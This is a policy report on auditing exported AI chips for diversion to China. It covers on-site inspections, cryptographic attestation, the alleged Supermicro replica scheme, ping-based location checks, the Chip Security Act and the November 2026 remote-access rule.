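When inspectors choose sites at random, many of their visits are to honest companies. Avellar and Grunewald consider on-site inspections too expensive for routine use and would reserve them for high-risk exports. CNAS proposed more checks on risky buyers and fewer on trusted cloud companies, with a possible exemption for purchases of eight chips or fewer.

Suppose 20 of a country's 1,000 sites are diverting chips and auditors can visit 200 sites a year. If they chose at random, they would visit four of the 20 on average. Now suppose BIS scores sites by risk and flags 200, including 12 of the 20. Visiting only the flagged sites would uncover all 12, if every visit succeeded. But the other eight could keep diverting chips indefinitely, and smugglers would learn what a low-risk company looks like.

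If auditors instead made 150 visits to flagged sites and 50 random visits to the rest, they would find nine or ten of the 20 on average. That is two or three fewer, but every company would face some chance of a visit. The random visits would also test the scoring. If auditors found no diversion at any of those 50 sites, BIS could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 6 percent of the unflagged sites were diverting chips. BIS can't estimate this from its current end-use checks because they aren't random.

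Combining random and risk-based selection is better than using either alone, but the right split depends on how accurate the risk scores are. BIS has little evidence on that, so it would be safer to start with a large random share and reduce it only if flagged sites fail much more often than randomly chosen ones.

A tip from an employee may be more useful than any score. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) supports a bill that Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025. The bill would give informants 10 to 30 percent of any penalty resulting from their report, along with confidentiality and protection against retaliation. BIS can impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction, so reporting a $100 million diversion could earn an informant $20 million to $60 million if BIS imposed the maximum. The model is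 a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, which has paid informants more than $2.2 billion.

People who could report chip smuggling include employees of server makers, distributors, resellers and data centers. But as Grunewald acknowledges, many smugglers are small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia with no presence in the United States. If BIS can't collect a penalty from them, the informant gets nothing. A fixed reward for any tip that led auditors to missing chips would avoid this problem but would need another source of money.

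Some sites will also produce fewer tips than others. A large data center has many technicians who might notice empty racks, while a shell company may have only two or three employees, all of them involved. Auditors would still need random visits to reach companies like that. Those visits would also help protect informants, because a company that regularly gets unannounced inspections can't tell which one followed a tip.

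## Inspecting a data center

Suppose two auditors arrive at a data center in Malaysia that should hold 10,000 AI chips in 1,250 servers. They plan to open 59 servers, enough for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one problem if 63 servers are missing or fake. They must also check that the chips they see are the registered ones, that the chips work, and that nobody has staged the room for the visit.

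### Documents, notice and hosts

Under the procedure that Avellar and Grunewald outline, the company first submits its export license, end-use statement, inventory, rack map and shipping logs. These documents prove little by themselves, but they commit the company to a list of serial numbers before it knows which ones the auditors will check.

Auditors can also use the paperwork to check whether the site could plausibly run the chips. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 1,250 servers need around 12.5 megawatts, not counting cooling. If the company's power contract is for only 2 megawatts, the auditors should ask where the rest of the servers are.

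Repair records are another clue. Nvidia gives no service or support to illegally diverted systems, according to a company statement in Gerut's *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (2026). A site running 10,000 chips might replace about 45 a year, so a year with no repair claims would be suspicious.

Compiling the documents might take the operator a few days the first time and a few hours after that. The rack map can identify customers by code numbers, since the auditors don't need names to find a server.

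Requesting documents before an inspection warns the company that a visit is coming. BIS could avoid this by requiring every holder to file updated documents each quarter. Auditors could then arrive with an hour's notice, which gives the operator time to find an escort but not to truck in borrowed servers. Someone would always have to be on call to let them in, which is a small burden for a large data center with night staff but a bigger one for a firm with 50 chips in a rented rack.

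Avellar and Grunewald also want the company to submit the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. For unannounced visits, the company could keep a standing list. Inspectors can check identity cards against the list in minutes, without using customer data. In the Supermicro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm, so auditors should also confirm the role of anyone from outside the company with that person's employer.

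### Counting and opening servers

On site, the auditors walk every aisle and compare the racks with the map. Two people might count 1,250 servers in an hour or two, and the operator only has to provide an escort. Counting can reveal a large shortage, but auditors can't tell a working server from an empty case this way. The operator can cover customers' names and switch off screens beforehand, as long as the servers stay visible.

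The auditors should draw their random sample only after the count. Rolling dice in front of the operator shows that they aren't singling out one customer's machines. One auditor should then stay in the server hall, because an employee who knew which machines were selected could move labels between machines.

For each selected server, the auditors compare the serial number on the case with the register and examine the label for tampering. They then compare the serial number with the one stored in the server's electronics. Most servers contain a small management computer that can display the stored number while the main machine keeps running. The check takes minutes and reveals nothing about a customer's work. But the operator controls the management software and could alter what it displays, so a match is weak evidence.

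Opening a server provides better evidence. The operator moves the customer's work elsewhere, shuts the machine down and slides it out. The auditors count the chip modules and compare the serial numbers on their labels with those the register lists for that server. They read the module labels because heat sinks usually cover the chips. This inspection would reveal an empty case, but a smuggler could still have installed broken chips or counterfeit modules.

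Opening 59 servers directly costs only about $2,800 in lost rent if customers pay $3 per chip per hour and each server is out of service for two hours. Interrupting a large training run can cost more, because the run spreads one calculation over many servers and stopping one can stall the rest. At the same price, a half-hour delay to a run on 8,000 chips would waste $12,000. The auditors should therefore let the operator choose a convenient time that day, such as just after the run has saved its progress, while one auditor keeps the server in view.

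Customer data sits mainly on the server's drives and in its memory. The memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, and the operator's technician can remove the drives before the auditors approach. The technician should also handle all the equipment, so that the auditors only look and read.

### Proving that a chip is genuine

Attestation is the strongest test of whether a chip is genuine. It works as follows:

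1. The auditor generates a long random number and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip uses its built-in secret key to sign that number, along with a short report on its identity and its built-in software.
3. The auditor verifies the signature with a matching *public key*, which can check signatures but can't create them.
4. A certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the public key belongs to a genuine chip of the declared model.
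5. The auditor looks up the chip's identity in the register.

A company can't reuse an old reply, because each new random number needs a new signature. A replica with a perfect label also fails, because it lacks the key.

But a valid signature doesn't prove that the reply came from the server in front of the auditors. The company could put a dummy in the rack and forward the random number over the internet to the real chip in Shenzhen. To rule this out, the auditors should disconnect the server from every network, look for wireless equipment, and run the test over a short cable. Timing the reply can also help, though it is mainly useful for remote checks.

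Auditors could combine a quick test of every chip with a slower test of a sample. First, the operator would run attestation over the network on all 10,000 chips without opening any servers. The auditors would then disconnect the 59 randomly chosen servers and repeat the test on the 472 chips inside. If the company had been forwarding requests for missing servers, the second test would reveal this if the sample included any of those servers.

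Inspectors could also run a standard calculation on each disconnected server and compare its speed with the specifications. This would catch chips that identify themselves correctly but no longer work properly. It would also help detect a cheap imitation containing a stolen key, although extracting a key from a chip would take skilled laboratory work.

The signed report contains no customer files or AI models. The operator can remove the customer's drives and start the server from a clean one. The operator's own laptop can carry the messages, because changing them would make the signature check fail. The auditors therefore don't have to connect their equipment to the operator's systems. Restarting and testing might add half an hour per server, but technicians can prepare several at once.

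The test depends on the manufacturer, which has to issue the certificates and protect its signing keys. Some older chips may not support the test, and for those auditors would have to rely on opening the server and running the calculation.

### Servers still in boxes

A company may have good reasons to store servers, such as their arriving before its building was ready. But a chip can't attest without power, and an ordinary warehouse may not have enough electricity or cooling to run AI servers, some of which need liquid cooling.

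Auditors could instead choose a few boxed servers at random and accompany them to a working data center for testing. The operator would have to pay for transport and repacking, and opening the factory packaging might reduce the servers' resale value. New servers contain no customer data, so confidentiality is less of a problem than in a running data center.

Even a small sample would expose large-scale substitution. If half the boxes in a warehouse contained replicas, opening five would give a 97 percent chance of finding at least one.

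After a successful test, the auditors could repack the server and put a numbered seal on the box. At the next visit, they would only need to check that the seal was intact and genuine. Seals suit boxed servers better than installed ones, because nobody needs to open a boxed server for repairs.

BIS should also ask for an explanation when chips stay in storage for more than a few months. Chips lose value as newer models appear, so a company that leaves thousands in boxes gives up a lot of income. If the company refuses to open the boxes, as Megaspeed did when Nvidia's staff visited, auditors should treat everything inside as unverified.

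### The alleged replicas in the Supermicro case

In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men over Supermicro servers that allegedly went to China: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that they arranged for an unnamed Southeast Asian company to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 as the supposed end user, and that a logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

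The men allegedly placed thousands of non-working replicas where the servers should have been. Prosecutors say the men showed replicas to Supermicro's auditors in August 2025 and prepared some of the same ones for a Commerce Department check that December. Before that check, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. The Justice Department describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection, but does not say whether the replicas fooled the Commerce officer.

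Supermicro's compliance staff grew suspicious enough to hold shipments and start audits. But *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* says Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data center space. The news outlet KION reports an allegation that one auditor was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment the buyer had paid for, while Sun supplied photos and videos of the staged servers.

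Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The court will sentence him in September 2027, as Constantin reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). His plea does not prove the charges against the others or every detail of the indictment.

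Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The criminal trial is due in 2027, according to Gerut's *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026). Chang remains a fugitive.

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors also charged Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive, with conspiring with Liaw and Chang to divert servers, including for Megaspeed and its customers, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment* (2026). Shao is also a fugitive (Inquisitr, *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers*, 2026). After the server maker's compliance staff put a hold on Megaspeed in early 2025, Liaw allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Megaspeed through a Japanese company. Auditors who visited Megaspeed with a list of its own purchases would not have known to look for these servers.

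Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. The company said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct violated its policies and that it was cooperating with the government. In August, Supermicro (2026) announced that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that any current senior manager knew of the alleged scheme. That finding does not cover Liaw, who had already left. The company also dismissed some employees for breaking its policies or code of conduct.

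### Checks that would have exposed the replicas

If the replicas were non-working, as prosecutors allege, an auditor could have exposed them by trying to switch on a few. Some easier checks might also have exposed them.

| Check | Would it have exposed the replicas? | How a smuggler could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Count the boxes | No | – |
| Compare labels with the register | Probably not, if the labels carried the right numbers | – |
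| Examine labels for tampering | Possibly, since heat and fresh glue can leave marks | Print convincing new labels |
| Weigh the boxes | Possibly, if the replicas were lighter | Add weight |
| Open the case | Probably, if chip modules were missing | Install broken or counterfeit modules |
| Switch the server on | Yes | Use a cheap working server |
| Run attestation with the network disconnected | Yes | Steal a genuine chip's key |

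Auditors might have found the problem before traveling. Epoch AI attributes roughly 80,000 chips to the case. That many chips would fill about 10,000 servers and need at least 100 megawatts. The auditors could have asked the landlords whether the leases were real and asked the power company whether it could supply that much electricity. They could also have requested footage from the warehouse's loading dock, which might have shown the real servers leaving.

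An unannounced visit would have made it harder to change the labels, but the auditors would still have needed to open boxes, because the replicas allegedly used in December had been available since at least August. If they had put a hidden mark on each item they checked in August, they could have found in December that a box they had already checked had a new serial number.

Technical tests are useless unless the auditor carries them out. Auditors should accept no hospitality from the company and should take their own photographs, because a photograph supplied by the company doesn't prove that the equipment shown is a real server or that it is at the site.

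Better tests in August would also have come too late for much of the hardware. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth had reached China by mid-May. Auditors would have needed to visit within days of delivery to have much chance of stopping those shipments.

### Resolving mismatches and writing the report

Even an honest site will have some mismatches. If about 45 chips in 10,000 need replacing each year, about two of the 472 in the sample would be replacements from the past year, and the operator may have forgotten to register them.

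| What the auditors find | Possible innocent cause | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| An unregistered chip in a registered server | Unreported repair | The manufacturer's record of the old and new chips |
| A server missing from its rack | A move within the building, or a repair | The server itself, or confirmation from the repair firm |
| A serial number one character off | Typing mistake | The number stored in the electronics |
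| One chip in eight that doesn't reply | Failed chip | The manufacturer's examination of the chip |
| Eight chips in one server that don't reply | Failed power supply or main board | A repeat test after repairing the server |
| A genuine chip that the register lists elsewhere | Late paperwork for an authorized transfer | The authorization and confirmation from the previous holder |

A replica and a server with a broken power supply can look the same at first, because neither turns on. The auditors should therefore photograph the machine and ask for a repair before deciding whether it is a replica. If the chips attest after the repair, the machine is genuine.

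For other mismatches, the auditors should get the operator's explanation in writing before revealing what evidence they plan to check. They can resolve a mismatch such as a server in the wrong rack before they leave, but the manufacturer might take a week or two to confirm a repair. If the operator could tamper with the evidence in the meantime, the auditors can seal the server. Sealing an eight-chip server for two weeks would cost the operator about $8,000 in lost rent at $3 per chip per hour, so the auditors should do it only when a photograph and a copy of the records aren't enough.

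Auditors should consider the number of mismatches as well as the explanation for each. Two unregistered replacements would fit the expected failure rate, but forty would be too many, and the auditors should then open more servers even if the operator had a plausible explanation for every one.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend photographs with the time and location attached, and screenshots of the matching inventory records. These let a supervisor check the auditors' work later, which was often impossible with the BIS case files that the Inspector General reviewed. Satellite positioning may not work indoors, so the auditors should also photograph the building's entrance. Before the pictures leave the site, the operator can review them for customer names, but it should not be able to delete any that show a discrepancy.

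The final report goes into a BIS database, where officials can use it to plan another visit or decide on a license renewal. It lists the serial numbers checked, any discrepancies, the operator's explanations and the auditors' recommended follow-up. It should also distinguish between the 1,250 servers they counted, the 59 they opened and the 472 chips that attested with the network disconnected. It should list each unresolved discrepancy by serial number so that the next auditors know which server to ask for.

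## Checking location without a visit

Two auditors can test several hundred chips in a day, but a smuggler may then have weeks to act before the next visit. Remote checks could cover the time between visits. One method times how long a chip takes to answer a message. Others use cameras or require the owner to mail a chip to an inspector. In December 2026, Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require some kind of check on exported AI chips.

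### Timing a chip's replies

*Ping-based location verification* times a chip's response to a *ping*, a short message that prompts a reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply can come only from nearby. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), preferred this method to satellite positioning (GPS), which is much more precise but easier to falsify.

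Imagine that a company has registered a chip at a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and that a trusted server stands in Singapore. A check would work like this:

1. The server sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its built-in secret key, as in an attestation during a visit, and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and verifies the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied.
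4. Software converts the reply time into a maximum distance and compares it with the location in the register.

The conversion is simple:

*greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2*

Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 2 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, because a signal would need at least 17 milliseconds to get there and back. Signals in ordinary glass fiber travel at only about two thirds of the speed of light, so the chip is probably within 200 kilometers. But 300 kilometers is the safer limit because it holds however fast the connection is.

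A slow reply narrows down the chip's location much less. A reply after 40 milliseconds gives a limit of 6,000 kilometers, which includes both Johor and Shenzhen. The chip may be far away, or it may be in Johor on a busy network or a roundabout cable route. Signing the number also takes time, and each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometers to the limit. The server should therefore ping the chip many times and use the fastest reply.

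Servers in different cities can narrow the area. If the chip also replies quickly to a server in Kuala Lumpur, it must be where the two circles overlap. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but a circle of that size around a data center in southern Johor would include part of Singapore and many other buildings in Johor. Pinging would therefore not reveal that the owner had sold the chip to an unapproved firm across town.

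### How timing can fail

Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could delay replies to hide a chip's location, or use fast private connections to make it seem closer than it is. Someone who took over a trusted server could falsify the measurements directly.

Slowing the replies would not help an owner much if the rules required a fast one. The owner in Johor, for example, could have to produce at least one reply within 2 milliseconds each day or fail the check. Honest owners could do this only with a trusted server nearby, which is one reason Avellar and Grunewald want dense networks of servers near countries with a high risk of diversion. Fast connections would also do little to defeat the check if the calculation already assumes that signals travel at the speed of light. A compromised server or a stolen chip key would be a more serious threat, because the reply times could then look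 normal.

The method is fairly cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the built-in software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Someone has already built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100.

### Chips that are switched off

It is easier for a smuggler to keep a diverted chip offline, so that it never replies to a ping, than to fake a reply. Pinging would therefore reveal most diversions through missing replies, but a chip can fail to reply for many innocent reasons.

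The biggest known example of chips that pinging could not locate is in Hong Kong. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage there, waiting for shipment to mainland China. Beijing had let some H200s in but had not approved large-scale imports, so the stockpile is not in itself evidence of smuggling. But it is larger than Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 for all the chips smuggled to China in 2024 and 2025. As long as the chips stay unplugged, pinging cannot show whether they have been moved to the mainland.

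Pinging also cannot locate chips between export and installation. The real servers in the Supermicro case would not have had to respond to a ping in Southeast Asia before they allegedly went on to China.

BIS could partly solve this by requiring owners to explain why chips are unresponsive. For example, owners could have to connect each chip within 60 days of delivery and account for any chip that stops responding for more than a week. At a site with 10,000 chips, about 45 failures a year and two-week repairs, only about two chips would be unresponsive because of failures at any one time. Electrical work could disconnect a whole hall for a day, but 500 chips that stayed unresponsive for a week would justify a visit.

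Some owners keep their data centers off the internet for security. Auditors would have to visit these data centers unless the owners connected them so that they could be pinged.

### Fixed cameras and video tours

Avellar and Grunewald propose fixed cameras for data centers, like those that nuclear inspectors use and the remote-controlled ones that UN inspectors installed at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. Each camera would have its own cryptographic identity, so an auditor could confirm which camera the pictures came from. Each would also be in view of another camera, which would record any tampering. Laser scanners could monitor the same space, so a cheat would have to fool two kinds of sensor at once.

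Cameras record only the outside of a server, so their footage can't distinguish a working machine from a good replica. They are more useful after auditors have visited and tested the servers, when footage of the loading dock can show whether any have left. A site with 1,250 servers has only a few doors large enough for moving them in bulk, so cameras at those doors would produce far less footage to review than cameras in every aisle. But door cameras would be less likely to catch an employee carrying out a few chips by hand.

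Where fixed cameras aren't practical, an auditor could direct a live video tour. An employee would walk through the building with a camera while the auditor told them which rack to show, which server to open and what code to hold up. Unpredictable instructions would rule out old footage and make AI-generated video harder to use, though Avellar and Grunewald still regard real-time fakes as a significant threat. They recommend cryptographically signed timestamps and location data, which would make forgery harder but not impossible.

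Replicas can also fool a live tour, however good the video is. Those in the Supermicro case would have looked as convincing live as in photographs. The auditor could reduce this risk by pinging the chips during the tour and asking the employee to unplug the machine on screen. If the chips kept replying, they would have to be somewhere else. An accomplice could try to switch off the real chips at the same moment, but that would be harder to arrange than showing a replica on camera.

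### Asking the owner to mail in a chip

BIS or an accredited auditor could also issue a *random return request*, picking a serial number from the chip register and telling the owner to send in that chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a deadline of 24 to 48 hours and delivery to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office through an established carrier such as DHL. Staff would check the chip and return it. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

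The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. It doesn't fully prove this, because a flight from Hong Kong to Kuala Lumpur takes only about four hours. The company could also send a replica, or a different chip labelled with the right serial number. Embassy staff should therefore run an attestation instead of relying on the label, but that would require test equipment, secure storage and training. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

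They expect little disruption for owners, since data centers already replace faulty chips, but that depends on having spares. If a server with eight chips sat idle for a week while one was away, the owner would lose about $4,000 in rent at $3 per chip per hour. Requests for 60 chips, each from a different server, would cost about $240,000. With spares and two hours of work per server, the cost would fall to about $3,000. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a reserve of chips to lend out.

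Mailing also works better for some hardware than for others. A technician can remove a single H100 module from a server. In Nvidia's largest racks, though, the GPUs share circuit boards with ordinary processors, so the owner would have to send the whole board.

Asking buyers to send in a sample of their chips works best for small buyers. Inspectors could ask a shell company with 50 chips to send five, which would avoid a trip abroad. If the company had sold all 50, it would have no genuine chips to send.

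### CSET's comparison of visits and pings

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared five categories of method in *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise discussed with Tavenner in October 2026:

- physical inspections;
- mail-in inspections;
- video inspections;
- inventory management tools;
- geolocation, which includes GPS, pinging and estimating a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

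Of the methods assessed, only physical inspections and pinging were judged to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The others were not secure enough, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

Avellar and Grunewald reached a somewhat different view in a study published shortly before. They rated a method highly if state-linked groups, companies buying through shell companies and professional smuggling brokers would find it hard to evade.

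| Method | Effectiveness, according to Avellar and Grunewald | Access to the site | Meets all four CSET criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | High | Invasive | Yes |
| Pinging | High | Not invasive | Yes |
| Mail-in request | High | Relatively invasive | No |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, but only during setup | No |
| Live video tour | Medium | Relatively invasive | No |

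The main disagreement is over mail-in requests. CSET's caution seems right if embassy staff only read serial numbers, but attestation would remove much of the problem. Avellar and Grunewald's high rating for pinging looks generous by their own standard, because they describe ways a well-equipped opponent could evade it.

The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that met their criteria, pinging and physical inspections. For each scenario, they modeled each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to detect. In every scenario, pinging was expected to detect at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections.

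The result is plausible for a large programme. Even on the lowest estimate, six random visits a year to each site would cost $2.5 million per million chips, about as much as the low estimate for a network of ping servers. But the servers could check every connected chip daily, while the visits would take six months to have a 95 percent chance of discovering a diversion. Doubling the number of chips would also hardly raise the cost of the servers.

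Visits should cost less than a full server network for a very small programme. Twelve visits a year to two data centers would cost $180,000 at $15,000 each, compared with $2.5 million a year for the network. CSET's finding is therefore best read as applying to large numbers of chips spread over many sites, where the fixed cost of the servers matters less.

The simulation also can't show how well either method would work against real smugglers. Nobody has run pinging or chip inspections on a large scale, so the chance that a smuggler would defeat each one has to be an assumption. Running ten million scenarios tests many combinations of assumptions, but it can't correct an assumption that is wrong in every scenario. Counting detected chips per dollar also leaves out other benefits of a visit, such as evidence about who controls the servers.

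Feldgoise himself said that pinging has serious limitations and that visits would be a useful supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results. He expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter. CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria.

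### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia has developed software that estimates a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's tool for managing groups of GPUs, covers about 100,000 GPUs, according to Voltgrid News. Megaspeed alone imported more than that. Nvidia also plans location checks for *neoclouds* (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. As of November 30, 2026, it had given no start date.

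Nvidia introduced its fleet software as opt-in. Honest operators may want it to help manage their equipment, but a smuggler has no reason to install it. It could become a much better safeguard if Nvidia made it a condition of sale or support, or BIS made it a condition of a license.

*The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) argues that Nvidia built its business so that it never needed to know where its chips ended up. Daily location data would make it hard for Nvidia not to know, but the company would still have a commercial reason to be lenient with a good customer. BIS should therefore receive at least the failed checks directly, or be able to audit Nvidia's records of them.

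### What the Chip Security Act requires

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. A version that the House Rules Committee (2026) received as a proposed amendment in June would give the Commerce Secretary one year to require a *chip security mechanism* for covered chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether the chips have been illegally diverted to "destinations of concern".

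Physical checks can satisfy this requirement of the Chip Security Act. The committee's March text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), defines a mechanism broadly enough to include software, hardware and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Pinging is another of roughly four options, and Commerce would decide which to require. The Act could therefore provide a legal basis for a standing audit, but it would not guarantee one.

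Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists company attestations as an option. If these are only written statements, they would add little, because a smuggler would sign a false one. The Commerce Department would have to ask for more to meet the bill's standard of reliable verification.

Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. She also thinks the one-year deadline is too long given how fast AI is developing. Commerce could fix both problems by requiring unannounced visits in its regulations and acting before the deadline.

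The wording leaves two other gaps. If an owner illegally passes a chip to another firm in Malaysia, the chip has not reached a destination of concern, so a mechanism could meet the requirement without detecting the transfer. A chip already installed in Malaysia would come under the new duty only when it was reexported or changed hands, and someone planning an illegal sale would not report it.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that carrying out the committee's version would cost the government $12 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money. That is a little over $2 million a year, which would pay for about 150 visits a year at $15,000 each if all of it went to visits. If Commerce chose visits as the main mechanism, companies would have to pay for most of them.

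The bill's best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual defense policy bill. The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8, 2026, and the House could vote on it that week. The text sets new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to the Reuters report *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Negotiators may have changed details of the March and June versions.

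Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, approved including the Chip Security Act and two other export control bills in a legislative package shortly before Nvidia's Jensen Huang testified to his committee, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The newspaper expected Congress to pass the package within days, but it was not yet law as of December 9. A year earlier, Nvidia had led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that got another chip measure removed from the defense bill.

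### The dispute over tracking

Supporters argue that better tracking would let the United States sell more chips. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the Act, argues that without it BIS must either restrict exports so broadly that buyers turn to Chinese chips or allow more exports and accept large-scale smuggling. A July 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee website similarly suggests that foreign partners could receive larger shipments with less paperwork. That would benefit honest buyers, but the Act's tracking requirement does not itself oblige BIS to approve more sales.

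The bill also has conservative support. In a Heritage Foundation commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) calls it a practical way to find out where the most advanced chips go. AI Frontiers argues more modestly that location data would help BIS decide where to send its few investigators. This claim is easier to defend, because even data that are sometimes wrong can help BIS choose whom to visit.

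The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America, which cites MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account.

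Foster has an interest in showing that his bill is workable, but Nvidia's own software supports him. The company is developing a product that estimates a chip's location from delays, so it is hard to argue that the method is infeasible. The association has a stronger case when it calls the method untested, since a prototype and an opt-in tool don't show how pinging would perform against smugglers or across millions of chips of different ages.

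Other critics doubt that location is worth knowing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Location data can't distinguish the two. This is a good reason to check customers separately, but a chip that should be in Singapore and turns up in Shenzhen is still evidence of a violation.

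The article also describes real-time tracking as infeasible at scale, partly because chips are inside servers in complicated facilities. That would be a serious problem for a system that tried to follow every chip to its rack, but under the Act, the question is only whether a chip has reached a destination of concern, and a daily ping is often enough to determine that.

Critics also fear that a tracking function could be used for surveillance or become a *backdoor*, a hidden way into the chip. They compare it to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that would have let law enforcement read private messages. The CAIS Action Fund replies that location checks don't decrypt anything, and that companies would keep the data and notify the authorities only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

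The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weak, because a chip can sign a random number without revealing what it is computing. But badly written software could create a security hole, so outside experts should test it before manufacturers install it on millions of chips. Letting companies keep the data protects customers' privacy, but BIS would then depend on sellers to report their own customers.

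### Combining signals with visits

Pings can check the location of connected chips every day, but only auditors can open boxes or confirm which building the chips are in and who owns them. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using pings as a first line of detection, with occasional video checks, and visits for high-risk exports or suspicious results.

Auditors should first visit soon after delivery to confirm which building the chips are in and test some of them. From then on, servers would ping every connected chip daily. If 80 chips stopped responding, the owner would have two days to explain. A repair record from the manufacturer might be enough, or an auditor could ask for a live video tour that afternoon. If the chips were still missing, auditors would go to the site without further notice.

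Pings could save many routine visits. Cutting random visits to each site from six a year to two would lower the chance of reaching a site within six months of a diversion from 95 to 63 percent. If pings independently revealed 90 percent of diversions, the combined chance of detection would be about 96 percent (1 − 0.1 × 0.37). The 90 percent figure is invented, and a smuggler prepared for both kinds of check would lower the combined chance.

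Some visits should remain random, even at sites where every chip replies on time, because a company that could fake its replies would never set off an alarm. During these visits, auditors could test the pings by disconnecting a few servers and confirming that the remote system recorded the right chips as silent.

Chips in storage need a separate visit schedule because they are unplugged and can't respond to pings. With two visits a year, the chance of discovering a diversion of these chips within six months would stay at 63 percent. Auditors should keep visiting warehouses about six times a year, or seal the boxes and limit how long an owner may leave chips unplugged.

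## Checking who uses the computing power and for what

If a chip registered in Johor answers a ping from Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it can't be in China, but its user could be. A customer in Shenzhen can open an account with the data center's operator, upload software and data, run them on the chips in Johor, and download the result, such as a trained AI model. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on a portable drive. An auditor who inspected every server in the building would find no sign of a violation.

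Until November 2026, using advanced AI chips remotely was generally legal, even where shipping them would have required a license. A new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

### What the November 2026 rule requires

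Under the rule, an exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the site will give certain companies "direct or indirect access" to a significant volume of computing power. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, which is the same test used for chip sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case.

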